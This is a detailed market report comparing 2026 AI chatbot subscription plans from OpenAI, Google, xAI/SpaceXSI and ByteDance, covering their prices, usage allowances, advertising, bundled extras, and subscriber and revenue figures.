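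The reversal may have removed the $200 Pro plan's price advantage over the $100 one. Fritz AI reported that the $100 plan's normal Codex allowance was five times that of Plus, and Fortune called the $200 plan "Pro 20X". On those figures, Pro 100 originally cost as much per unit of work as Plus, while Pro 200 cost half as much. If the multiples still applied when OpenAI doubled the smaller plan's allowance, Pro 100 now allows ten times as much work as Plus and costs the same per unit as Pro 200, so the only reason to buy the larger plan would be to do more work.

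In late November, OpenAI fixed a mistake that had counted too little usage for work done with GPT-6.2. Paying users could then reach their limits up to 40 percent faster, according to Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. At worst, an allowance that had lasted seven days would last five.

Since December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have had a single allowance, measured in tokens, for both ChatGPT and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Quick "Instant" chats don't count toward it, but harder questions do, so asking many of them leaves less for programming with Codex.

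OpenAI expected that most people wouldn't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but some Plus subscribers disagreed within a day. One reported on Reddit using a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a pace that would exhaust it in 28, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. That experience may not be typical, and the billing correction had taken effect at almost the same time, so it is hard to blame the shared allowance alone. Still, users had good reason to ask for a clearer explanation of how their work turned into tokens, because they can see how much allowance they have left but can't easily tell how much the next request will use.

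### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and is gradually extending them to other regions. Its system matches the topic of the current conversation and what the user seems to want with each advertiser's text, web page and targeting choices. If several ads fit, the system ranks them partly by relevance and partly by each advertiser's bid. The selected ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT makes an image and disappear when the image is ready.

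When personalization is on, OpenAI can choose ads using a user's earlier chats, ChatGPT's memory of them and the ads they have interacted with. When it is off, users still see ads based on the current chat and basic information such as language and general location. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI doesn't show ads in temporary chats or in conversations about subjects such as health and politics, and it doesn't accept political ads. It also doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, which it identifies partly by estimating age from how someone uses the service.

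OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers. The company runs ads on separate systems, and advertisers can't change or rank responses. ChatGPT has no access to the ad shown under its answer unless the user shares it. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked an ad, but don't receive the conversations.

If OpenAI keeps to these rules, a hotel can't pay to be on a list of recommended hotels, but it can buy an ad below the list. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI does keep to them. Even with the systems separated, OpenAI will earn more if people spend longer in ChatGPT and talk more about things they might buy. It has publicly committed not to optimize for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue, but that commitment will be harder to keep if ads become a large part of its income.

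Reviewers objected more to the ads on Go because its subscribers are already paying. Fritz AI advised readers to think hardest about this plan for that reason, and iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier* called the ads "the catch". OpenAI responds that the free tier and Go require a lot of expensive infrastructure, and that ads help keep both affordable.

Free users in regions with ads can turn them off by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation, but Go subscribers, who pay $8, can't. To avoid ads, they must either return to the free tier and accept those limits or pay another $12 for Plus. The ads bring in money from Go and also make it a less attractive substitute for Plus, much as a lower usage limit would.

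### Users, subscribers and revenue

OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Several outlets reported the figures, including ПРАЙМ in *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), which credited Bloomberg.

News reports compared the total with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI announced in February, which would mean the number had doubled in nine months. But *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the February figure covered only individuals, while the December one includes businesses. OpenAI hasn't said how the new total divides between them.

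OpenAI also reported in February that it had more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. This figure allows a fairer comparison.

| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Over 900 million | About 1.2 billion |
| Individual subscribers | Over 50 million | Not given |
| Paying business users | Over 9 million | Not given |
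| All paying customers | Over 59 million | Over 100 million |
| Paying share of weekly users | About 6.6 percent | About 8.3 percent |

On this count, the number of paying customers grew by roughly 70 percent, much faster than the number of users, so the share of users who pay rose. This assumes that OpenAI counted business customers the same way both times. It is also unclear whether the December total includes people in India who were still on a free year of Go.

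OpenAI's quarterly revenue passed $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, up about 50 percent from the previous quarter, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). The Turkish outlet also put annualized revenue at $50 billion, based on a recent pace of about $4.2 billion a month.

These figures cover the whole company and don't separate out what consumers pay. If all 100 million subscribers paid $20, they would bring in $2 billion a month, less than half of the total. Go subscribers pay less, especially in India, while Pro subscribers pay at least five times as much. Unless Pro is very popular, most of OpenAI's revenue probably comes from other sources, such as developers and large companies that pay by usage.

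### Did Go take customers from Plus?

In January OpenAI called Go its fastest-growing plan. A new, cheap plan that had just opened in 170 countries was almost certain to grow quickly, and many of the buyers could have downgraded from Plus. Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Go Globally and Plans U.S. Ad Tests in ChatGPT* described Go more favorably, as an added step for turning free users into paying ones.

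At US prices, OpenAI loses $12 a month when a Plus subscriber moves to Go and gains $8 when a free user does, so three upgrades from the free plan offset two downgrades from Plus. The number of upgrades needed is probably lower, because someone who leaves Plus also stops using its expensive models and may start seeing ads.

OpenAI bills all these plans monthly and lets Plus and Pro subscribers switch to Go at the end of a billing period. Subscribers who switch lose Sol and most of their agent use, so those who rarely needed either are the most likely to do it.

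The total number of subscribers doesn't show how many people moved from Plus to Go, since a person who switches counts as one subscriber before and after. It does show that many people began paying during 2026, because switching plans alone couldn't have raised the total. In July, the AdNews opinion article *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026) started from the premise that paid subscriptions had dropped. If there was such a drop, OpenAI had more than recovered from it by December, and customers moving to Go wouldn't have caused it, because they would still have been paying.

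The best evidence of whether Go drew subscribers away from Plus would be the number of Plus subscribers before and after Go arrived in each country. Average revenue per individual subscriber would also help, but it would fall even if Go took nobody from Plus, because Go's new customers pay less. OpenAI's public totals include neither figure. Since January, OpenAI has left the larger models out of Go, put ads on it, and given free users much of what Go once sold, which suggests that it wants to keep Go and Plus clearly distinct.

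## Google's AI Plus, Pro and Ultra

Google's entry plan, AI Plus, costs $4.99 a month in the United States, about $3 less than ChatGPT Go or Meta One Core. AI Pro costs $19.99, and AI Ultra has two tiers, at $99.99 and $199.99. All the plans include cloud storage for photos, files and email, which Google has sold by subscription as Google One since 2018. Many of its AI subscribers were therefore already paying Google before it offered a chatbot.

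### What each plan includes

The prices below come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini* as of late November 2026. Some of the quantities come from Google's longer comparison for Google One.

| | Free | AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra 5x | AI Ultra 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price per month | $0 | $4.99 | $19.99 | $99.99 | $199.99 |
| Gemini allowance (free tier = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
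| Gemini 4 models listed | None | Hydrogen | Hydrogen, Neon | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon |
| Credits for Flow, a video studio | 100 a month plus 50 a day | 200 a month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 a month | 25,000 a month |
| Storage | 15 GB | 400 GB | 5 TB | 20 TB | 30 TB |
| YouTube subscription | None | None | Premium Lite | Premium family | Premium family |

Google describes the free allowance only as "standard limits". AI Plus and the $199.99 plan both cost about $2.50 for each multiple of that allowance, while AI Pro and the $99.99 plan cost about $5. The $20 AI Pro plan is poor value on quantity alone. Its buyers are presumably paying for the better models, storage or YouTube, though these models use up the allowance faster.

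Free users can make images in Gemini, but videos require at least AI Plus. Google used to publish daily limits, which in April were 20 images on the free tier, 50 on AI Plus, 100 on AI Pro and 1,000 on Ultra, plus two, three or five videos on the paid plans. Since May, images and videos have drawn on the same allowance as questions, so a subscriber who makes several videos in an afternoon may have little left for research. People who run out can buy extra credits.

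Flow has its own credits, and the free tier seems to include a surprising number of them. Someone who opened Flow every day for 30 days could use up to 1,600 free credits, eight times the 200 that Google lists for AI Plus. AI Plus subscribers may also get the daily credits, but Google doesn't list them for that plan.

AI Pro includes subscriptions that have little to do with chatbots. Google Home Premium keeps 30 days of recorded events from home cameras, and Google Health Premium offers fitness and sleep coaching. AI Pro also includes YouTube Premium Lite, which removes ads from most videos. Ultra subscribers get a fuller version of YouTube Premium, which Google extended from one person to a household in November. Tom's Guide's *Google just gave its $99 AI Ultra plan a free upgrade* reported a household benefit on 19 November, and Google's descriptions changed to a family plan between the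 16th and the 25th.

Unlike Meta, Google includes its always-on agent, Gemini Spark, in these plans. In May it promised Spark only to Ultra subscribers in the United States. A later student offer lists a "24/7 personal AI agent" in AI Pro, so Google seems to have extended Spark to that plan.

### Price changes during 2026

AI Plus cost $7.99 a month when it launched in the United States early in the year. On 8 June, Google cut the price to $4.99 and raised the storage from 200 to 400 GB (Li, 2026, *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump*). Meta had announced its own $7.99 plan on 27 May, so the two companies' entry prices matched for twelve days.

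The annual price of AI Plus fell from $79.99 to $49.99, or about $4.17 a month, according to Gizchina's *Google AI Plus Is Now $4.99 a Month*. Gizchina noted that the cut followed Apple's announcement of a new AI version of Siri, but the timing alone is weak evidence that Google was responding to Apple.

At its I/O developer conference in May, Google (2026) introduced the $100 Ultra plan and cut the price of the larger one from $250 to $200. Android Authority's *The biggest issue with Google One just got even worse* (2026) interpreted the new plan as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had recently added $100 plans. That seems likely, since Google had previously offered heavy Gemini users nothing between $20 and $250.

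Google kept AI Pro at $19.99 but raised its storage from 2 to 5 TB in April and in May began including YouTube Premium Lite, which it valued at $8.99 a month.

Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, reported that from 9 October free users would have only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and AI Plus subscribers would lose Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google later told AI Plus subscribers by email that they would lose the Pro models on 13 November, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*. Anyone who wanted to keep choosing a Pro model would have to move to AI Pro, which is four times the price of AI Plus.

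By late November AI Plus subscribers had the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so their chatbot may not have got worse. But when AI Plus launched in the US, Google advertised its best model as a reason to buy the plan, and it now reserves its Pro models for people who pay at least $19.99. OpenAI separates Go from Plus in much the same way.

### Storage that comes with a chatbot

People often start paying Google because their photos no longer fit in the free 15 GB, and Google has gradually bundled Gemini with paid storage. When AI Plus launched in the United States, Google automatically gave its benefits to everyone who already had the 2 TB storage plan. By May it had removed that plan from the Google One website, Android Authority reported, and in June it labelled the $9.99, 2 TB subscription AI Plus. Storage-only plans are still available in the United States, but only up to 200 GB, so someone who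 needs 2 TB for photos now has to buy an AI plan.

The Android Authority article called for the return of the plain $10 plan and suggested that Google sell Gemini as a flat-fee add-on. It also complained that AI Plus put Gemini in Gmail but not in Docs, Google's word processor, so customers had to spend $20 to get the basics. In November, Google still named Docs only in its descriptions of AI Pro and Ultra.

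A column in 9to5Google's *Google One*, however, calls these subscriptions one of the best deals in technology, mainly because of everything they include besides the AI. The two writers may want different things. The bundle is cheap for a household that needs the storage and watches YouTube, but confusing for someone who wants only one part of it.

Storage also makes a subscription hard to cancel. A person with 300 GB of photos who stops paying for AI Plus is 285 GB over the free limit, and Google warns that exceeding it interrupts Gmail, Photos and Drive. They must delete most of their photos, move them elsewhere or keep paying. Canceling ChatGPT Plus means losing the larger models and some usage. Losing Meta's extra app features doesn't make canceling comparably hard.

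### How much of the price is for the AI?

One way to estimate what the AI costs is to subtract the price of the same storage bought alone from the plan's price. TechRadar's *Google One is hiding one of its best value cloud storage plans* lists 200 GB at $2.99 a month. That report is older, but in the spring PhoneArena's *Google's $20 AI plan just got a huge storage jump* listed Google's other storage plans at $1.99 for 100 GB and $9.99 for 2 TB, prices that had not changed for years.

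AI Plus launched in the US at $7.99 with 200 GB of storage. Subtracting $2.99, the price of 200 GB alone, leaves $5 for Gemini and the other extras. Since June the plan has included 400 GB, a size Google doesn't sell separately. That storage should be worth at least as much as 200 GB, so the remainder is now $2 at most.

| Version of AI Plus | Price | Storage bought alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
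| 200 GB, at the US launch | $7.99 | $2.99 | $5.00 |
| 400 GB, since June | $4.99 | At least $2.99 | $2.00 or less |
| 2 TB, since June | $9.99 | $9.99, before Google relabelled it | $0 |

AI Pro leaves a similarly small remainder. Two terabytes of storage at $9.99 and YouTube Premium Lite at $8.99 add up to $18.98, which leaves $1.01 of the $19.99 price for Gemini, three more terabytes of storage, and the home and health subscriptions.

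The remainder is a fair measure of what the AI costs someone who would have bought the storage anyway. A person with 2 TB of photos gets twice the free Gemini allowance at no extra cost, while a person who needs only 15 GB has to pay the full $4.99 for the same allowance. Google offers no version without storage that would show the price of the AI alone.

Subtracting the list price of storage from the bundle price also doesn't show what Gemini costs Google. The remainder is zero for a 2 TB customer, but Google still pays for that customer's inference. Google may be giving up some of its profit on storage to get people using Gemini, or it may expect most storage customers to use the chatbot so little that they cost almost nothing. The list price of storage also includes profit, and subtracting it treats the whole bundle discount as a discount on the AI. The discount could equally be applied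 to the storage, which would make the AI $4.99 and the storage free.

### From Indonesia to the United States

Google first sold AI Plus in Indonesia, in September 2025. The plan cost 75,000 rupiah a month, with half off for the first six months, according to *Google Unveils “AI Plus” Subscription* by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. The full price was roughly $4.50. Before expanding the plan, Google described the early reception as "really positive" but gave no number of buyers, Gadget Hacks reported.

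The plan then reached India at 399 rupees, with an introductory price of 199, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google AI Plus Plan Now Starts at $4.99/Month, Down From $7.99*. The full price was the same as ChatGPT Go's. Indian subscribers could share the plan with up to five family members, according to Google's *Do more with AI for less*.

Google launched AI Plus in the United States in early 2026, as part of the final group of 35 countries and territories in its rollout. New American subscribers paid half price for two months. By April, AI Plus was also on sale in Meta's later test countries, Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia.

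At first Google charged Americans far more than Indians, as OpenAI does. The Indian price, about $4.50, was 44 percent below the American price of $7.99. In June Google cut only the American price, which reduced the difference to about 10 percent. Americans now pay close to the price Google had set for Indonesia and India.

The low Indian price applied only to the entry plan. ICAI listed AI Pro in India at 1,950 rupees a month in 2025, or about $22, slightly more than Americans paid. Google evidently discounted small usage allowances in a poorer country but not large ones, which fits the fact that a heavy user's computing costs the same everywhere.

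Google also raised the price of Google One plans in Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey on 27 July 2026. Prices had already risen in February 2025 in all of these countries except Algeria. The repeated increases probably have more to do with inflation and weaker currencies than with the cost of AI.

### Free subscriptions for students and phone buyers

Google has given students long free periods of its standard plan. In 2025 it offered American college students 15 months of AI Premium, since renamed AI Pro, after first trying a 50 percent discount. Android Central's *Google One* described a version that ran until June 2026 for students who proved their enrollment in August 2025. A newer offer provides one year of AI Pro with the full 5 TB of storage, worth about $240 at the monthly price.

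A student whose files fill even a small part of the 5 TB will have a strong reason to start paying when the free year ends. Google can also rely on students getting used to the chatbot, as OpenAI did with its free year of Go in India.

Google also gives trials to buyers of its Pixel phones. In Japan, it offered six months of AI Pro with the Pixel 10 Pro models until the end of October 2026. Buyers of the standard Pixel 10 in more than 30 countries got six months of the 2 TB storage plan instead.

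Telephone companies also sell Google One. In the United States, T-Mobile customers could buy storage plans at $5 a month for 500 GB, or $15 a month for 2 TB with unlimited photo storage, according to Android Central. People who subscribe through another company must change or cancel the plan through that company, which adds a step to switching chatbots.

### What Alphabet counts

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users when Alphabet reported its third-quarter results in October 2026 (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). Xinhua didn't specify whether the figure, which includes people who don't pay, was weekly or monthly, so it isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

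Alphabet's subscription total doesn't show how many Gemini users pay for AI. A year earlier, the company had more than 300 million paid subscriptions, "led by Google One and YouTube Premium", according to 9to5Google (2025). That total includes music, video and storage subscriptions as well as AI, and it counts subscriptions rather than people, so dividing it by the number of Gemini users would give a meaningless paying share of 30 percent.

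The split between AI subscribers and other Google One customers is clearer in older figures. In May 2025, Google One had 150 million subscribers, of whom "millions" had the AI Premium plan. Even nine million would have been only 6 percent of the total.

The same calculation would be harder to interpret today, because Google turned its 2 TB customers into AI Plus subscribers, which could have added many people to any count of AI plans without new sales. A count of AI Pro and Ultra subscribers would be more useful, though it would still include students on a free year and people who subscribed for the 5 TB of storage.

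Alphabet's revenue figures are too broad to show how well Google's AI plans are selling. Google Services, the division that includes consumer subscriptions, took in $96.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.35 billion came from search and related advertising. The other $33 billion or so includes YouTube advertising, phone sales and subscriptions. If ten million people paid full price for AI Pro, they would bring in about $600 million a quarter, or 0.6 percent of the division's revenue.

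## xAI's SuperGrok and X Premium

Until October 2026, people could pay for xAI's chatbot, Grok, by buying either a SuperGrok plan or X Premium, a paid membership of the social network X that included more use of Grok. On 12 October the company merged the two into The X Subscription, which costs $8, $30, $100 or $200 a month. Existing SuperGrok and X Premium subscribers can keep their old plans and prices, but new customers choose from the combined range.

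Elon Musk controls both products. xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Social Media Today. SpaceX went public in June. The company expected Musk to keep more than half of the votes for directors, according to its amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) notes that SpaceX has since renamed xAI SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceX also acquired Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, which is now part of the same subscription.

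### The old plans

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 only for people who already paid for X, according to a timeline by Metronome. A few months later, *A Look at X Premium+* (Guevara, 2024) reported that Grok came only with Premium+, which cost $16 a month and removed ads from the main feeds. X's cheaper plans, Basic at $3 a month and Premium at $8, did not include Grok at the time.

X raised the price of Premium+ to $22 in December 2024 and to $40 in February 2025 but did not change the prices of Basic and Premium, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*. X's *Premium+ Price Adjustment* lists more access to Grok 3, xAI's new model, as the first reason for the increase, and also mentions the ad-free feed and payments to creators. Members who wanted only the ad-free feed had to pay the higher price too.

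SuperGrok was for people who wanted the chatbot without an X membership. In July 2025, Willison listed it at $30 a month and SuperGrok Heavy at $300 a month. The Heavy plan included Grok 4 Heavy, a stronger version of the then-new Grok 4. xAI added a $100 plan, SuperGrok Plus, in 2026.

xAI also tried a cheaper plan, SuperGrok Lite, which Musk showed in a March 2026 screenshot at $10 a month. Subscribers could make a handful of images and videos a day, with videos limited to six seconds at low resolution, and could chat for twice as long as free users (PiunikaWeb (2026)). Business Today (2026) reported that only selected users could buy it at first.

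By April, Premium+ included SuperGrok, while the $8 Premium plan had only "Enhanced Grok access", according to ShareAllAI's *AI Subscription Comparisons* (2026). A SuperGrok subscriber who also wanted X without ads could get both by switching to Premium+ for another $10, while buying the two plans separately would have cost $70.

X set its membership prices by country. In Canada, the 2025 increase raised Premium+ from 29 to 56 Canadian dollars, roughly the same as the new American price at the exchange rate of the time. SpaceXSI lists its current plans only in US dollars, before tax, though customers may see a local price at checkout. It hasn't advertised a low-priced version for poorer countries like the ones OpenAI and Google launched in India.

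### One subscription for Grok, Cursor and X

The prices and usage multiples below come from SpaceXSI's price list as of late November 2026. The limits on images and video come from *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026). The price per unit is the monthly price divided by the usage multiple.

| | Free | Plus | Premium | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price per month | $0 | $8 | $30 | $100 | $200 |
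| AI allowance (Plus = 1) | "Limited" | 1 | 4 | 15 | 50 |
| Price per unit of allowance | None | $8.00 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $4.00 |
| Images | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video | No | No | Yes | Up to 1080p | Up to 1080p |
| Grok Bot, an agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ads on X | Standard | Fewer | None in most places | None in most places | None in most places |

Annual subscribers get twelve months for the price of ten. All paid plans include a checkmark on X, creator tools and some use of Cursor. The more expensive plans have faster replies, and Super and Ultra subscribers get priority when Grok is busy.

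Ultra is by far the cheapest way to buy a large amount of AI use. Two Super subscriptions would also cost $200 but provide 30 units, compared with Ultra's 50. Google's $20 plan, by contrast, costs twice as much per unit as its $5 plan. SpaceXSI gives hardly any volume discount between its $8 and $30 plans, so the main reasons to move up to Premium are the agent, video and the ad-free feed.

Each subscriber gets one weekly allowance that covers both Grok and Cursor. Chat, images, voice and Grok Bot use it at different rates, and a long video or coding job uses far more than a short question. Subscribers who use up the allowance can buy credits, at a higher price per action, or wait for the weekly reset. In the meantime, they can still chat within the free limits.

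SpaceXSI shows subscribers what percentage of their allowance they have used but, like Meta, doesn't publish the size of the allowance. The allowance covers only Grok models, so programmers who use another company's model in Cursor pay for that separately.

SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) describes Premium as combining plans that used to cost $90 a month. That total is consistent with $30 for SuperGrok, $40 for Premium+ and $20 for Cursor Pro. But if Premium+ already included SuperGrok, as it did in April, nobody needed to buy both. The realistic saving is then half, from $60 for Premium+ and Cursor Pro to $30 for Premium.

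Other subscribers save less. Premium costs the same as SuperGrok did, so a person who doesn't use X or Cursor saves nothing, though SpaceXSI promises more usage for the same price. Ultra is $100 cheaper than SuperGrok Heavy. Plus costs $2 less than SuperGrok Lite but doesn't include video, which Lite did. A new customer who wants even short clips has to pay $30, three times the price of Lite.

The $3 Basic plan also has no successor. In March, Coursera said X plans offered expanded access to Grok from $3 a month. The cheapest combined plan costs $8.

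According to Leviim, existing subscribers who switch plans on the web get a refund for the unused part of their old plan but can't switch back. People who pay for Lite mainly to make videos, or for Basic to get a few extras on X, have good reason to keep their current plan.

### What free users can do

Grok required a paid subscription until December 2024, when xAI made it free to all X users. In 2026 the free tier still covered ordinary questions, but its limits were hard to find. SpaceXSI promises "limited" chat and agent requests without giving numbers, and in April ShareAllAI said free access depended on location.

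The largest change to free use in 2026 came in January, when X limited image generation through the Grok account on its network to paying subscribers. The change followed people's use of Grok to make sexualized images of women and children from real photos, and had little to do with computing costs. X argued that the limit would help it hold people accountable if they broke the law or its rules. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app at the time.

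By October the free plan included a limited number of images but no video, according to Leviim. Cost is a likely reason. Developers pay SpaceXSI between 2 and 8 cents for an image and up to 25 cents for each second of the sharpest video. At that rate a 15-second clip costs $3.75, and 26 clips cost nearly as much as a $100 subscription. SpaceXSI's own costs are presumably lower than these prices, but a free user who made one such clip a day would still be expensive.

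### Subscribers and revenue

SpaceX reported about 4.4 million subscribers to X Premium and Premium+ and 1.9 million to the SuperGrok plans in the prospectus it filed on 20 May 2026, before its share sale, according to Social Media Today. Grok had about 117 million monthly users and X about 550 million.

These figures separate X plans from Grok plans, but they don't show how many people paid for Grok, because SpaceX counted Premium+ subscribers under X even though they also had SuperGrok. The 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers alone were about 1.6 percent of Grok's monthly users. Adding every X subscriber, on the assumption that they all used Grok, raises the share to 5.4 percent. Both shares are below ChatGPT's 8.3 percent, although ChatGPT's would be smaller if OpenAI counted its users by the month.

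The newsletter theinnovationattorney divided all 6.3 million subscribers by X's 550 million users to get 1.1 percent, and compared that with Spotify's 45 percent. The gap is real, but it is weak evidence about Grok because most X users go there to read posts, which they can do for free.

SpaceX doesn't report revenue from Grok subscriptions separately. It disclosed only that combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025. The Information estimated this combined revenue at about $1 billion a year as of February 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026).

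That estimate is plausible given the number of subscribers. If 1.9 million people paid $30 a month for SuperGrok and 4.4 million paid $8 for X Premium, the total would be $1.1 billion a year, with more than 60 percent from SuperGrok. The real split could be quite different. Annual discounts and lower prices in some countries would reduce the total, while the $40 and $300 plans would raise it.

Newer financial results are even less helpful. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports second-quarter AI revenue of $2.56 billion, up 247 percent from a year earlier. ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* attributes the growth to new cloud contracts and to Grok and X subscriptions, without giving the share from each.

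SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Most of that can't have come from chatbot subscribers. SpaceX rents computing capacity to other AI companies, and Anthropic alone agreed to pay it $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter. Subscriptions at the February rate would bring in about $250 million a quarter, roughly 3 percent of the AI revenue. Subscription revenue may have grown since then, but it would have to be many times larger to match the revenue from renting out computing capacity.

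The combined plans will probably make it harder to tell how well Grok sells, because subscribers to the old SuperGrok plans had chosen to pay for Grok alone.

### How X's bundle differs from Meta's

Meta and SpaceXSI now both sell an $8 plan that combines a chatbot allowance with extras on a social network. X already had paying members when Grok launched, and it used the chatbot to make membership more valuable and later to raise its price. Meta instead offered its chatbot free to billions of people before it widely sold either chatbot or app plans.

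X and Meta also charge for different social media features. X's $8 plan includes a checkmark, and its $30 plan boosts replies more and removes most ads. Meta reserves its badge and paid promotion for its professional plans, while Core offers extras for personal use.

SpaceXSI has also added financial benefits. It lists 6 percent interest on money kept in X Money, X's payment service, for Premium subscribers and for Plus subscribers who have their pay deposited there. At that rate, $6,000 would earn about $360 a year, which would offset the annual cost of Premium for someone whose bank pays no interest.

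The prices diverge above $8. SpaceXSI has no standard plan at about $20, and SuperGrok didn't match that price either. A customer who finds Plus too small has to move up to the $30 plan, which costs $10 more than Meta One Premium. The $30 plan includes the company's agent and costs about $10 less than Meta One Premium and Muse Power together, although the allowances may be very different in size.

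Advertising may explain why X can offer an ad-free feed and Meta One doesn't. X sold $1.8 billion of ads in 2025, or less than 30 cents a month for each of its 550 million users. Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue was nearly $6 a month for each of its 3.60 billion daily users. Subscribers are probably worth more than average to advertisers on both networks, but X still loses little ad revenue when it removes ads for someone paying $30. If Meta removed ads for a Core subscriber, it could lose ad revenue equal to most of the $7.99 subscription price.

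## ByteDance's Doubao subscriptions in China

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began charging for its chatbot Doubao on 24 June 2026. Its three plans cost 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month in China. Everyday chat is still free, and subscribers pay mainly for an agent that does office work on their computers. Unlike Meta and SpaceXSI, which include social media benefits with their chatbot subscriptions, ByteDance lists no extras for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

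Doubao is China's most used chatbot. It had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026).

The plans cost about $10, $29.50 and $74 at 6.78 yuan to the dollar, the rate given for 3 June 2026 in Cheng's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*. Other reports use different rates. TechNode, for example, converted 68 yuan to $9.40.

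### From the App Store to the launch

Doubao's subscription prices first appeared on 4 May on its download page in Apple's App Store. ByteDance responded that the basic version would stay free and that it was still testing the details, according to Beijing Daily's *豆包拟推付费订阅服务* (2026).

On 1 June the company announced a closed test of the three plans. 闫 (2026) reported in *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* that Doubao's plan to charge was the top trending topic online by the next day. The test then reached more people, and 杨 (2026) reported on 10 June in *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* that some users had seen a prompt to subscribe when they used Doubao's expert mode.

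The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which Cheng cites, suggested that ByteDance waited until late June because it needed about a month to adapt Doubao's phone and computer versions for billing. The prices at launch were the same as in May.

### What each plan costs per unit of use

ByteDance calls its 68-yuan entry plan Standard. It says the plan includes at least five times the free allowance for expert mode, office tasks and similar features. The larger plans include four and ten times as much as Standard.

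| Plan | Yuan per month | US dollars | Yuan per year | Allowance (Standard = 1) | Yuan per unit, billed monthly | Yuan per unit, billed yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0.2 or less | None | None |
| Standard, student price | 38 | $5.60 | Not given | 1 | 38 | Not given |
| Standard | 68 | $10.03 | 688 | 1 | 68 | 57.3 |
| Enhanced | 200 | $29.50 | 2,048 | 4 | 50 | 42.7 |
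| Advanced | 500 | $73.75 | 5,088 | 10 | 50 | 42.4 |

The Enhanced plan costs about 26 percent less per unit than the Standard plan. The 500-yuan plan costs the same per unit as the 200-yuan plan, so the heaviest users get no further discount. SpaceXSI, by contrast, charges half as much per unit on its $200 plan as on its $8 plan.

ByteDance may have kept the unit price the same across plans because its computing costs rise in proportion to use. 黄 (2026), in *字节开始跟你算账了*, offers another explanation, that the 500-yuan plan is there to make 200 yuan look reasonable. Both could be true, and in either case a customer who isn't sure how much they will use loses nothing by starting with the 200-yuan plan.

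Besides the multiples, 杨 lists priority at busy times for all three plans, and more images and videos as the price rises, but gives no numbers. The 500-yuan plan also includes early access to new features and models. 黄 complains that ByteDance's token accounting is opaque, so subscribers can compare the plans but don't know how much work a unit covers.

Students who prove their enrollment can buy Standard for 38 yuan under a six-month offer that also gives them a larger free allowance. This is the lowest unit price, about a quarter less than the biggest customers pay on monthly billing. ByteDance also promised a discount for visually impaired people who use Doubao's video calls, according to *豆包正式推出专业版，连续包月 68 元起、最高 500 元* (杨, 2026).

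### An agent that works on the user's computer

The main paid feature is a new "office task mode". A user describes a goal, and Doubao breaks it into steps and carries them out with the user's files, browser, documents and spreadsheets. It can analyze data, make presentations, build websites and repeat a job on a schedule. It needs the user's permission to operate the computer.

In *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, 龙 describes a trial in which Doubao tidied a folder, found the text for a particular date in a document and scheduled it as a post on the social network Weibo. An ordinary chatbot could have written the text, but the user would have had to find the file and publish the post.

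Paying users get this mode with Doubao 2.1 Pro. Free users get limited access to it with 2.1 Turbo, according to Beijing News' *豆包专业版上线* (2026). In a user's test described in 虎嗅网's *豆包开始收费，68元到5088元一档* (2026), both versions analyzed a month of articles and made a slide presentation. The paid version took 6 minutes and the free one took 32. When it got stuck, the paid version tried three approaches at once, while the free version kept retrying the same one. This was only one test, but it suggests that subscribers may get a better agent as well as more access to it.

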